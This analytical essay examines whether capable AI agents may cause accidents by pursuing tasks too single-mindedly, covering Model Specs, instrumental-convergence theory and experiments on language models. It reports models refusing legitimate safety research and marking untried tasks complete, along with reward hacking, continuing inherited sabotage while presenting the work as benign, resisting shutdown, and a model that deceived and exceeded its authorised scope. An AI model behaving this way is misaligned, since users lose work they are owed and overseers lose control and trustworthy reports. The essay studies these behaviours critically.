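OpenAI now makes the charitable reading of instructions central to what it asks of its models. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it did so because models taking more consequential actions need judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach".

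In a passage of its revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in the cases its users didn't foresee, where its abilities are most needed. It also warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI says GPT should think about how the user would react to an overlooked consequence, raise it, and let the user decide. This is sensible in a conversation, but an agent working alone overnight may have nobody to raise it with and would then have to wait or guess.

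Several changes bear directly on accidents. GPT must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. Unless explicitly told otherwise, it must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the general principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

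The Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not of how they do behave. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI concedes that the models do not yet fully reflect it. The second step of the optimists' argument holds only if training selects for the behaviour the Spec describes, and rewarding models for passing tests may select for something else.

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles and the reasoning behind them, in the hope of forming its character rather than giving it a list of permitted acts. Amodei argues that nobody could write a complete list for everything people ask, and that training at the level of character generalises surprisingly well. His stated aim for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of the constitution.

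Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, as evidence that models already try to do what people mean. A language model plays a trading agent at a firm. One colleague warns it about insider trading while passing on news of a coming merger, and another says that a downturn may be near and that everyone is counting on the agent. The agent buys 2,000 shares in a company involved in the merger. Garriga-Alonso reads this as a subordinate taking a hint from a boss who wants deniability, and supports this reading with Apollo's finding that the rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when prompts strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it.

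That does look like a model trying to please. It is less reassuring about accidents, because the model concluded from fairly weak evidence that its managers wanted a crime. The optimists are counting on models to infer what people want without being told, and here that inference made things worse. Clear instructions also don't always work this well, as GPT-5's results on the realistic tasks in *ImpossibleBench* showed.

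One case from the discussion under the post is harder to classify. A critic asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long scanned PDF, and it invented them, then invented more when the critic asked for real ones. The critic thought the model was optimising to look helpful. Others called it ordinary hallucination, since any made-up answer to a request for quotations will resemble the quotations the user hoped for. A transcript alone probably can't show which explanation is right.

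### Bad habits that spread

A small amount of further training can also undo assistant training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI's place in the world. The resulting model nevertheless gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

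Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) reports on a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat in environments that Anthropic had used in real training, although the researchers had first made sure that it knew about the available cheats. As Amodei describes the result, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible, and after it cheated, it "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and went on to other destructive behaviour. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts restored good behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore limited evidence that a model will behave well as an agent.

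To stop cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour, Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating, on the grounds that it would help researchers understand the training environments. Amodei reports that this solved the problem because the model could cheat and still see itself as good. Garriga-Alonso counts the result as support for optimism. If one added sentence can break the link between cheating and broader misbehaviour, the model evidently has a workable idea of good and bad, which developers can use to steer its behaviour.

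Training seems to shift a model's whole character at once, so good conduct is easy both to instil and to lose. I therefore don't think this evidence decisively supports either side.

The experiment poses another problem for the accident argument, because a model playing a villain may cause harm deliberately rather than by accident. The new instructions stopped the cheating from spreading into other behaviour, but they did not stop the cheating itself, which is the part that resembles literal obedience.

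### Tests of whether models sabotage safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested for uncooperative behaviour in AI research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each task involved changing, improving or monitoring the behaviour of an AI model, so an assistant whose goals conflicted with the task's aim could quietly do the work badly.

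A separate language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. To make this convincing, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools. They varied the purpose of the research (such as reducing self-preservation or improving mathematical ability), its method, whether it threatened to replace the assistant, and whether a user was present.

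A language model that graded the transcripts flagged a few for possible sabotage, but people who read a sample of those found none. Most of the false alarms were cases where the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a second-best approach.

The researchers did find many refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, and sometimes on the grounds that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training. With no user present, the models often marked a task as complete without attempting it. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the researchers format their descriptions of the test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. An agent that refuses openly is much safer than one that follows instructions literally, but the researchers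 wanted what they asked for, and the models still prioritised something else.

In April 2026, Kirk, Souly and colleagues published a follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They tested four newer Claude models, in 297 scenarios according to UK AISI's post of the same name, and again found no spontaneous sabotage. Refusals had fallen almost to zero for the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7, although all four sometimes did only part of the task.

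In a harder test, the researchers had another model generate records of an assistant sabotaging its research, cut the records off at various points, and gave them to the tested model as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. Among the continued cases where the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work to the user as benign 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why.

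These results are good evidence against a common, easily triggered urge to undermine safety work. They have the usual limits. For example, models can often tell such scenarios from real use, and UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success. But there is a more basic problem with using them against the accident argument, which concerns a model that pursues its task too single-mindedly. The tests check for a model that works against its task, so a reckless agent could pass all 297 scenarios by doing the research well.

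The continuation test is more relevant because an agent on a long job continues from its own earlier steps, and by hour ten it may treat a bad step from hour two as established practice. Nobody has shown that the 7% rate at which the model continued sabotage carries over to ordinary overreach. If it does, the model would be a poor safeguard against its own mistakes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Evidence against the third step of the optimists' argument, that cooperation has held as capability grew, emerged in September 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After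 It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. Exceeding the task without asking is close to what the accident argument predicts, and this behaviour got worse in a model that was meant to be better at working alone.

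OpenAI's tests caught the problem and the company acted on them, and one bad model doesn't make a trend. Both points are reasons to expect fewer dangerous releases. But if cooperation depends on a developer testing for it and shelving the models that fall short, it doesn't happen by default. Garriga-Alonso's own evidence on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, fits this reading. Garriga-Alonso cites work by the research organisation FAR AI in which larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, and describes the overall result as "basically a wash".

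### Whether the record extends to stronger models

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of the optimists' description of current models, calling them pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). Hubinger objects to the fourth step, the extrapolation. So far, developers have mostly trained systems whose work they could check. Once models do work that people can't evaluate, training will reinforce whatever looks good to the grader. Hubinger also worries about reinforcement learning on very long tasks, where gathering resources and influence may help, so training would select for models that do it. Good behaviour on short, checkable tasks is weak evidence of how models will behave in either situation.

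Amodei's position is closer to Hubinger's than the essay's criticism of pessimists might suggest. Models already show many strange behaviours, and as they become able to finish longer tasks, some of those behaviours will become more focused and persistent. Amodei expects hidden faults in training to be especially likely to surface when AI systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they can do widens so much at that point. The essay therefore calls for several independent defences, including monitoring of models in use and tools for examining their internal workings.

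Garriga-Alonso gives two answers to the objection that models are still too weak to misbehave. One is that they are also too weak to hide their intentions in their chains of thought, where nobody has observed them scheming to take over the world. Garriga-Alonso sees no reason why they would suddenly start. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that models are secretly plotting, but a model could cause an accident without plotting anything. For example, an agent could break into somebody's server to finish its job while reasoning only about the job.

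The other answer is that developers can use each aligned model to help supervise and train the next. That would partly address Hubinger's worry about work that people can't check, if the supervising model detects the faults that matter. But Amodei argues, in a related context, that AI systems across the industry may fail in correlated ways because they share training methods and perhaps a small number of base models. A supervisor that has learned to treat finishing the task as success could approve the same overreach in its successor.

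## Instrumental convergence: why almost any goal might lead to seeking power

Hubinger worried that gathering resources and influence may help with very long tasks. According to an older argument, it helps with almost any task. If so, premise 3 of the accident argument, that the system pursues its goal hard enough for harmful means to become attractive, can be true even when the goal is neither strange nor malicious. Researchers have since proved parts of this older argument, but under assumptions that a language model may not meet.

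### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system with a goal will try to improve itself, clarify its goal and protect that goal from change. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

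Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a 2008 talk, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that such a robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. He said it would also break into other machines, copy itself onto them and steal resources, and he compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would acquire these subgoals because they help it play chess, even though nobody gave them to it. Its goal would also give it no reason to avoid hurting people.

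Omohundro argued that a real system would pursue its goal consistently because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that avoids every trap of this sort behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies until they behaved this way.

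I find this step doubtful for language models. Developers, not the models themselves, decide how to change a model's parameters, and they don't train it specifically to be consistent. Even a perfectly consistent agent needn't be single-minded, because it can care about chess, honesty and its neighbours' property at once. The optimists about current models could also accept Omohundro's whole argument and reply that assistant training explicitly counteracts the drives he describes, as he asked.

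Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program by definition cannot adopt Omohundro's tactics, however much computing power it has, because it searches over chess moves and guarding its power supply isn't one. This is right about an ordinary chess program, but a language model agent chooses among commands, some of which copy files, start programs or contact other machines.

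### Bostrom's thesis and the modest goal

In 2012 Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so, he inferred, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- improving one's own thinking
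- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Later authors often group these together as "power", meaning roughly the ability to influence what happens.

The thesis may apply even to a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips. The fixed target limits how much success can be worth, but the machine still has reason to keep making success more certain. Besides recounting, it could buy better sensors, guard the paperclips against theft, or make sure that nobody switches it off before the final count.

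Some goals give an agent no reason to seek power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The agent doesn't hoard resources or upgrade its own mind, because either would only delay the milk. This makes the goal safe, whereas the paperclip goal gives an agent no such reason to hold back. But asking for speed can also make a goal more dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials.

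### What Turner and colleagues proved

These examples show that some goals lead to seeking power and others don't, but they don't show which kind is more common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal answer. Its setting is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward on average.

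They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best total that an agent with reward function $R$ can achieve from state $s$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

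Turner and colleagues then prove that having more options usually means having more power. If the options from one state include a copy of all the options from another, differing only in the names of the states, then the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the state with more options as favour the other. Under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal.

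Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can settle in several different states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid settling in any particular one. Shutdown is one such state, and the agent cannot leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it altogether. For example, if the video game Pac-Man kept its rules but had its scoring replaced, the optimal player would still avoid dying straight away under most reward functions, because it can reach thousands of other endings by staying alive.

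Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when they are superhuman. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also conjecture but do not prove that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

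### A small case worked through

An agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Let $v_0$ be the value it places on shutdown and $v_1, v_2, v_3$ the values it places on the rest. Suppose all four values come independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each value is equally likely to be the highest, so

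$$P(\text{best outcome requires staying on}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. With 99 outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the figure would be 99%.

Now suppose that developers train the agent, and that 99% of the goals their training could produce rank a permitted shutdown first. The other 1% are random, as before. The figure becomes

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.0075$$

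or 0.75%. However many outcomes we add on the other side, it can't rise above 1%.

Both figures are consistent with the theorem. If we take a goal that ranks shutdown first and shuffle its values among the four outcomes, three-quarters of the shuffled goals rank something else first. The theorem gives every shuffle equal weight, but a training process may produce one of them ninety-nine times as often as all the others together. Turner and colleagues similarly note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage seeking power. The theorem therefore describes what to expect if we know nothing about a system's goal, but we can't use it to work out how far training has shifted a real system's likely goals from that baseline.

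A 0.75% chance would still matter if it applied separately to many systems. With a hundred independently trained systems, the chance that at least one prefers to stay on is $1 - 0.9925^{100}$, or about 53%. However, the 99% figure is invented, and models that share training methods aren't independent.

### How strong the tendencies are

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If the agent makes a single decision with no later choices, almost nothing follows about what it will choose, because random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two acts. This counts less against instrumental convergence than it may seem to, because resources are useful mainly for later choices, which this case rules out.

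When an agent faces a series of choices, Gallow does find that it tends to keep its desires and to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered one prize a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, with values drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten, for the same reason that the agent in the small case stayed on three times in four. Gallow also finds a tendency towards acts that leave less to chance, but sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance.

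However, an agent that tends to keep more choices open won't necessarily try to survive. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example works because the safe option leaves the agent no further choices, whereas staying alive usually leaves it many. But it shows that whether an agent that keeps its options open will also protect itself depends on the situation.

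Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Similarly, a superintelligent agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counters that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That's true, but neither author derives a probability for a real system.

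### Useful does not mean pursued

Thorstad disputes Bostrom's inference from what is useful for most of an agent's goals to what the agent will pursue. Money may be useful for most of an agent's goals, but the agent may have other goals that pursuing it would damage. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point about the sacrifice involved. A billion dollars would help with many of his ends, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it.

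The small case can show how much this matters. Suppose the four values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that staying on requires something the agent dislikes, which costs it $c$ on the same scale. It then stays on with probability

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

At $c = 0.25$ the probability is about 50%, so the preference for staying on has disappeared. At $c = 0.5$ the probability is about 27%. So a moderate dislike of the means can outweigh the advantage of having three options instead of one.

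A defender will answer that Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other things. The chess robot has no such concerns, and a misspecified goal may leave them out too. Thorstad replies that language models do understand these other things. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. But Bensinger's and Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because the answer doesn't show how much weight the model would give those reasons during a long task that it was failing.

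Thorstad is also criticising a different claim from premise 3. The argument he criticises requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he is right that the usefulness of power doesn't show that agents would go that far. Premise 3 requires only that harmful means, such as using somebody else's password or server, become attractive on some task. Premise 5 covers whether the harm then grows to a catastrophic scale.

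His best argument against the theorem replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, the danger is easy to fix, because we can offer AI systems a Dreamland. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about as much as shutdown. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

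I think this objection succeeds against arguments that count outcomes. The number of outcomes on each side of a choice depends partly on how finely we divide them, and an agent has no reason to care about our divisions. But Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on counting, because it starts from a particular goal. The chess robot would refuse to enter Dreamland because there is no chess there. The accident argument also starts from a particular goal, the task that somebody set, so we only have to ask whether power helps with that task, not whether it helps with most possible goals.

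### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

If Bostrom is right that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal, people can't easily correct a badly specified goal after they notice the mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reply that instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a machine that has the goal of making paperclips abandons it. The machine then makes no paperclips, but it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has.

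The best answer to this concerns how the agent evaluates the future. A defender whom *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post about the paper, quotes suggests that AIs will plausibly have preferences of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_{t_0}$ is what the agent values at the time of choosing, $t_0$. An agent like this judges the whole future by its present values. If it wants paperclips now, a future in which it has switched to making staples scores badly, so it has a reason to prevent the switch. The defender adds that people are roughly like this, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. An agent that instead judged each moment by whatever it would value at that moment would have no such reason.

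The timing problem is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, but a weaker one to the prediction that many agents will. Gallow's calculations support the prediction in simple cases. Suppose an agent will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose $a$. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever option it now prefers. If it also cares about the change itself, there are three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting $a$, keeping them and getting $b$, and changing them and getting $a$. If the values it assigns to these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

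Omohundro pointed out exceptions to goal preservation. For example, an agent might adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and reveal it to its rivals to deter them. And even if the timing problem removed goal preservation from Bostrom's list, the machine would still have a reason to acquire resources for whatever goal it had at the time.

### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney defends part of the thesis using decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene, and each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Tarsney defines an agent's power in a position as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. If one position allows every distribution that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If its range extends beyond the other's in every direction,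 as it might with extra money or computing power, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do in all such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with any of the others prefers the first position, because it is certain to get a good outcome there, compared with a chance of 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which position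 is more powerful without knowing something about what the agent wants.

Near-absolute power is different, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty will do well by almost any goal. Tarsney argues that most agents would find it tempting unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it cost too much. Let $u$ be the agent's expected success without seeking power, on a scale where a failed attempt is worth 0 and near-absolute power is worth about 1. The agent will accept a probability $p$ of failure as long as

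$$p < 1 - u$$

A machine that is 99.9% sure it has made its million paperclips has $u = 0.999$ and would accept at most a 0.1% risk that seizing power would fail. So a modest goal protects people while seizing power is risky, but not from a system so capable that it could seize power with almost no risk of failure. A machine with a 20% chance of completing its task would accept a risk of up to 80%. Because an agent that expects to fail at its task has little to lose by trying to seize power, even a modest task can be dangerous if it is difficult.

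Tarsney says the thesis may predict little in a world where many strong parties check each other and nobody can hope for absolute power. And one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would happily defer to the others, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

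### What a real system would have to be like

The thesis predicts harm from a real system only under certain conditions, and experiments on language models can test at least some of them.

A system has reason to seek power only if its goals extend far enough into the future. An agent that cares only about its next step has no use for resources that help only later, and in Turner and colleagues' model, the advantage of keeping options open can disappear when the agent values only the next reward. Language model agents fall somewhere between this short-sighted agent and one with long-term goals. A goal that lasts through a ten-hour task can make it worth obtaining a password in the first hour, but it gives the agent little reason to prepare for next year.

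It also needs to be able to plan, which means thinking of harmful means, predicting that they will work, and carrying them out over several steps. The chess program doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a language model that has learned to do a job in ordinary ways and never considers harmful ones. More capable systems are more likely to meet it. The reference entry *Instrumental convergence* observes that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, and argues that the thesis becomes truer as agents get better at achieving their goals.

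The model's competing concerns must be weak compared with its drive to complete the task, but it can still have them. For example, the agent that might delete the failing tests could care about what the user meant and still cheat on a hard job.

Finally, the harmful means must pay better than asking. If an agent needs access to a server and its user would grant it within a minute, it gains almost nothing by breaking in. Let $a$ be its chance of finishing the task if it asks and accepts the answer, and $b$ its chance if it simply takes what it needs. As before, $s$ is the strength of its pull towards the task, and $w$ is the weight it gives to what people want. It takes without asking when

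$$(b - a)\,s > w$$

Developers can make $a$ larger by having someone available to answer, and $b$ smaller by securing the server. But when the honest answer would be no and the task is impossible without the server, $a$ is zero. If the server is also poorly secured, only $w$ can stop the agent.

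## Experiments on whether language models pursue goals by harmful means

Several research groups have tested whether language models use harmful means when doing so would help them achieve a goal. In the early experiments, the results depended so heavily on wording that it was hard to tell whether a model was choosing harmful means or misreading a confusing prompt. Researchers have since tried to distinguish between these explanations.

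### Written answers to imagined scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than other models to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, breaking into computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The tested model answers each scenario once, and a second model judges whether the answer contains this kind of instrumental reasoning.

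Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the benchmark on 16 snapshots of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its later training. Using one model let them isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which is not possible when comparing finished models, because those usually differ in size, data and much else. After training on example answers, 25% of the model's responses counted as instrumental. The figure rose to 38% after training on preferences, peaked at 46% early in the reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and fell to 12% by the end. Between the first and last snapshots, 13 scenarios stopped producing an instrumental answer and 3 started.

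This is weak evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. Alparslan and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length, so some of the later decline could come from answers that were cut off before the model had committed to anything. Problems with checkable answers also rarely give a model any use for spare servers or continued operation, unlike the very long tasks that worried Hubinger.

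The wording of the scenarios matters even more. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short passages to the end of each scenario. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the first passage and 3% with the second. If a short passage can change the rate this much, the benchmark is weak evidence of what the model would do without one. It also measures only what a model writes about an imagined situation, where it has no tools and its answer has no consequences.

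### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, had models work through a series of maths problems in an environment where they could act. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. In Palisade's first results, reported by the newsletter Import AI (2025), OpenAI's o3 resisted the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When also told to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs, while all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied.

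Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't instructed to comply. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Palisade gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

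Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the user's instructions didn't make clear to the models whether to prioritize finishing the problems or accepting a shutdown that would prevent this. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with the shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no warning, and in 84% when the user had told it in advance to comply. (They counted any other response as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its answers, so these figures aren't comparable with Palisade's.) Compliance rose to 100% when they told the model that the shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.

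The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, which would be odd if they valued survival for its own sake. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small independent replication, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with the clarified wording.

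Palisade replies that it never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and agrees that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete the task. It also points out that clear wording did not eliminate resistance in every model. Anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

If clearer wording removes the behaviour, the fault lies in the specification and not in a drive to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore see the results as a sign that ambiguous instructions could cause accidents. Their reading is reassuring for someone who fears that models already have an agenda of their own, but much less so about premise 3, which requires only that a model treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its maths problems. The tests support that premise only in a mild form, however,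 because, as Thorstad notes, nobody would have been significantly harmed if the model had stayed on.

In the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one critic argued that explicit instructions can fix each bad behaviour separately, but that nobody can list every harmful means in advance. A defender of the post suggested a general rule against doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. Another participant asked whether telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent would have stopped the shutdown resistance. The reply was that it probably wouldn't have, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in such a strange situation. Gemini's chain of thought often included speculation that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. A model that tries to do what people mean can therefore still go wrong if it misjudges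 their intentions, and telling it to respect those intentions won't correct the mistake.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimp called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took such combinations as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

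Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI has similar faults: it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, and uses mentalistic language that the evidence doesn't justify. Some prompts also push the model towards the behaviour under study. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to achieve it.

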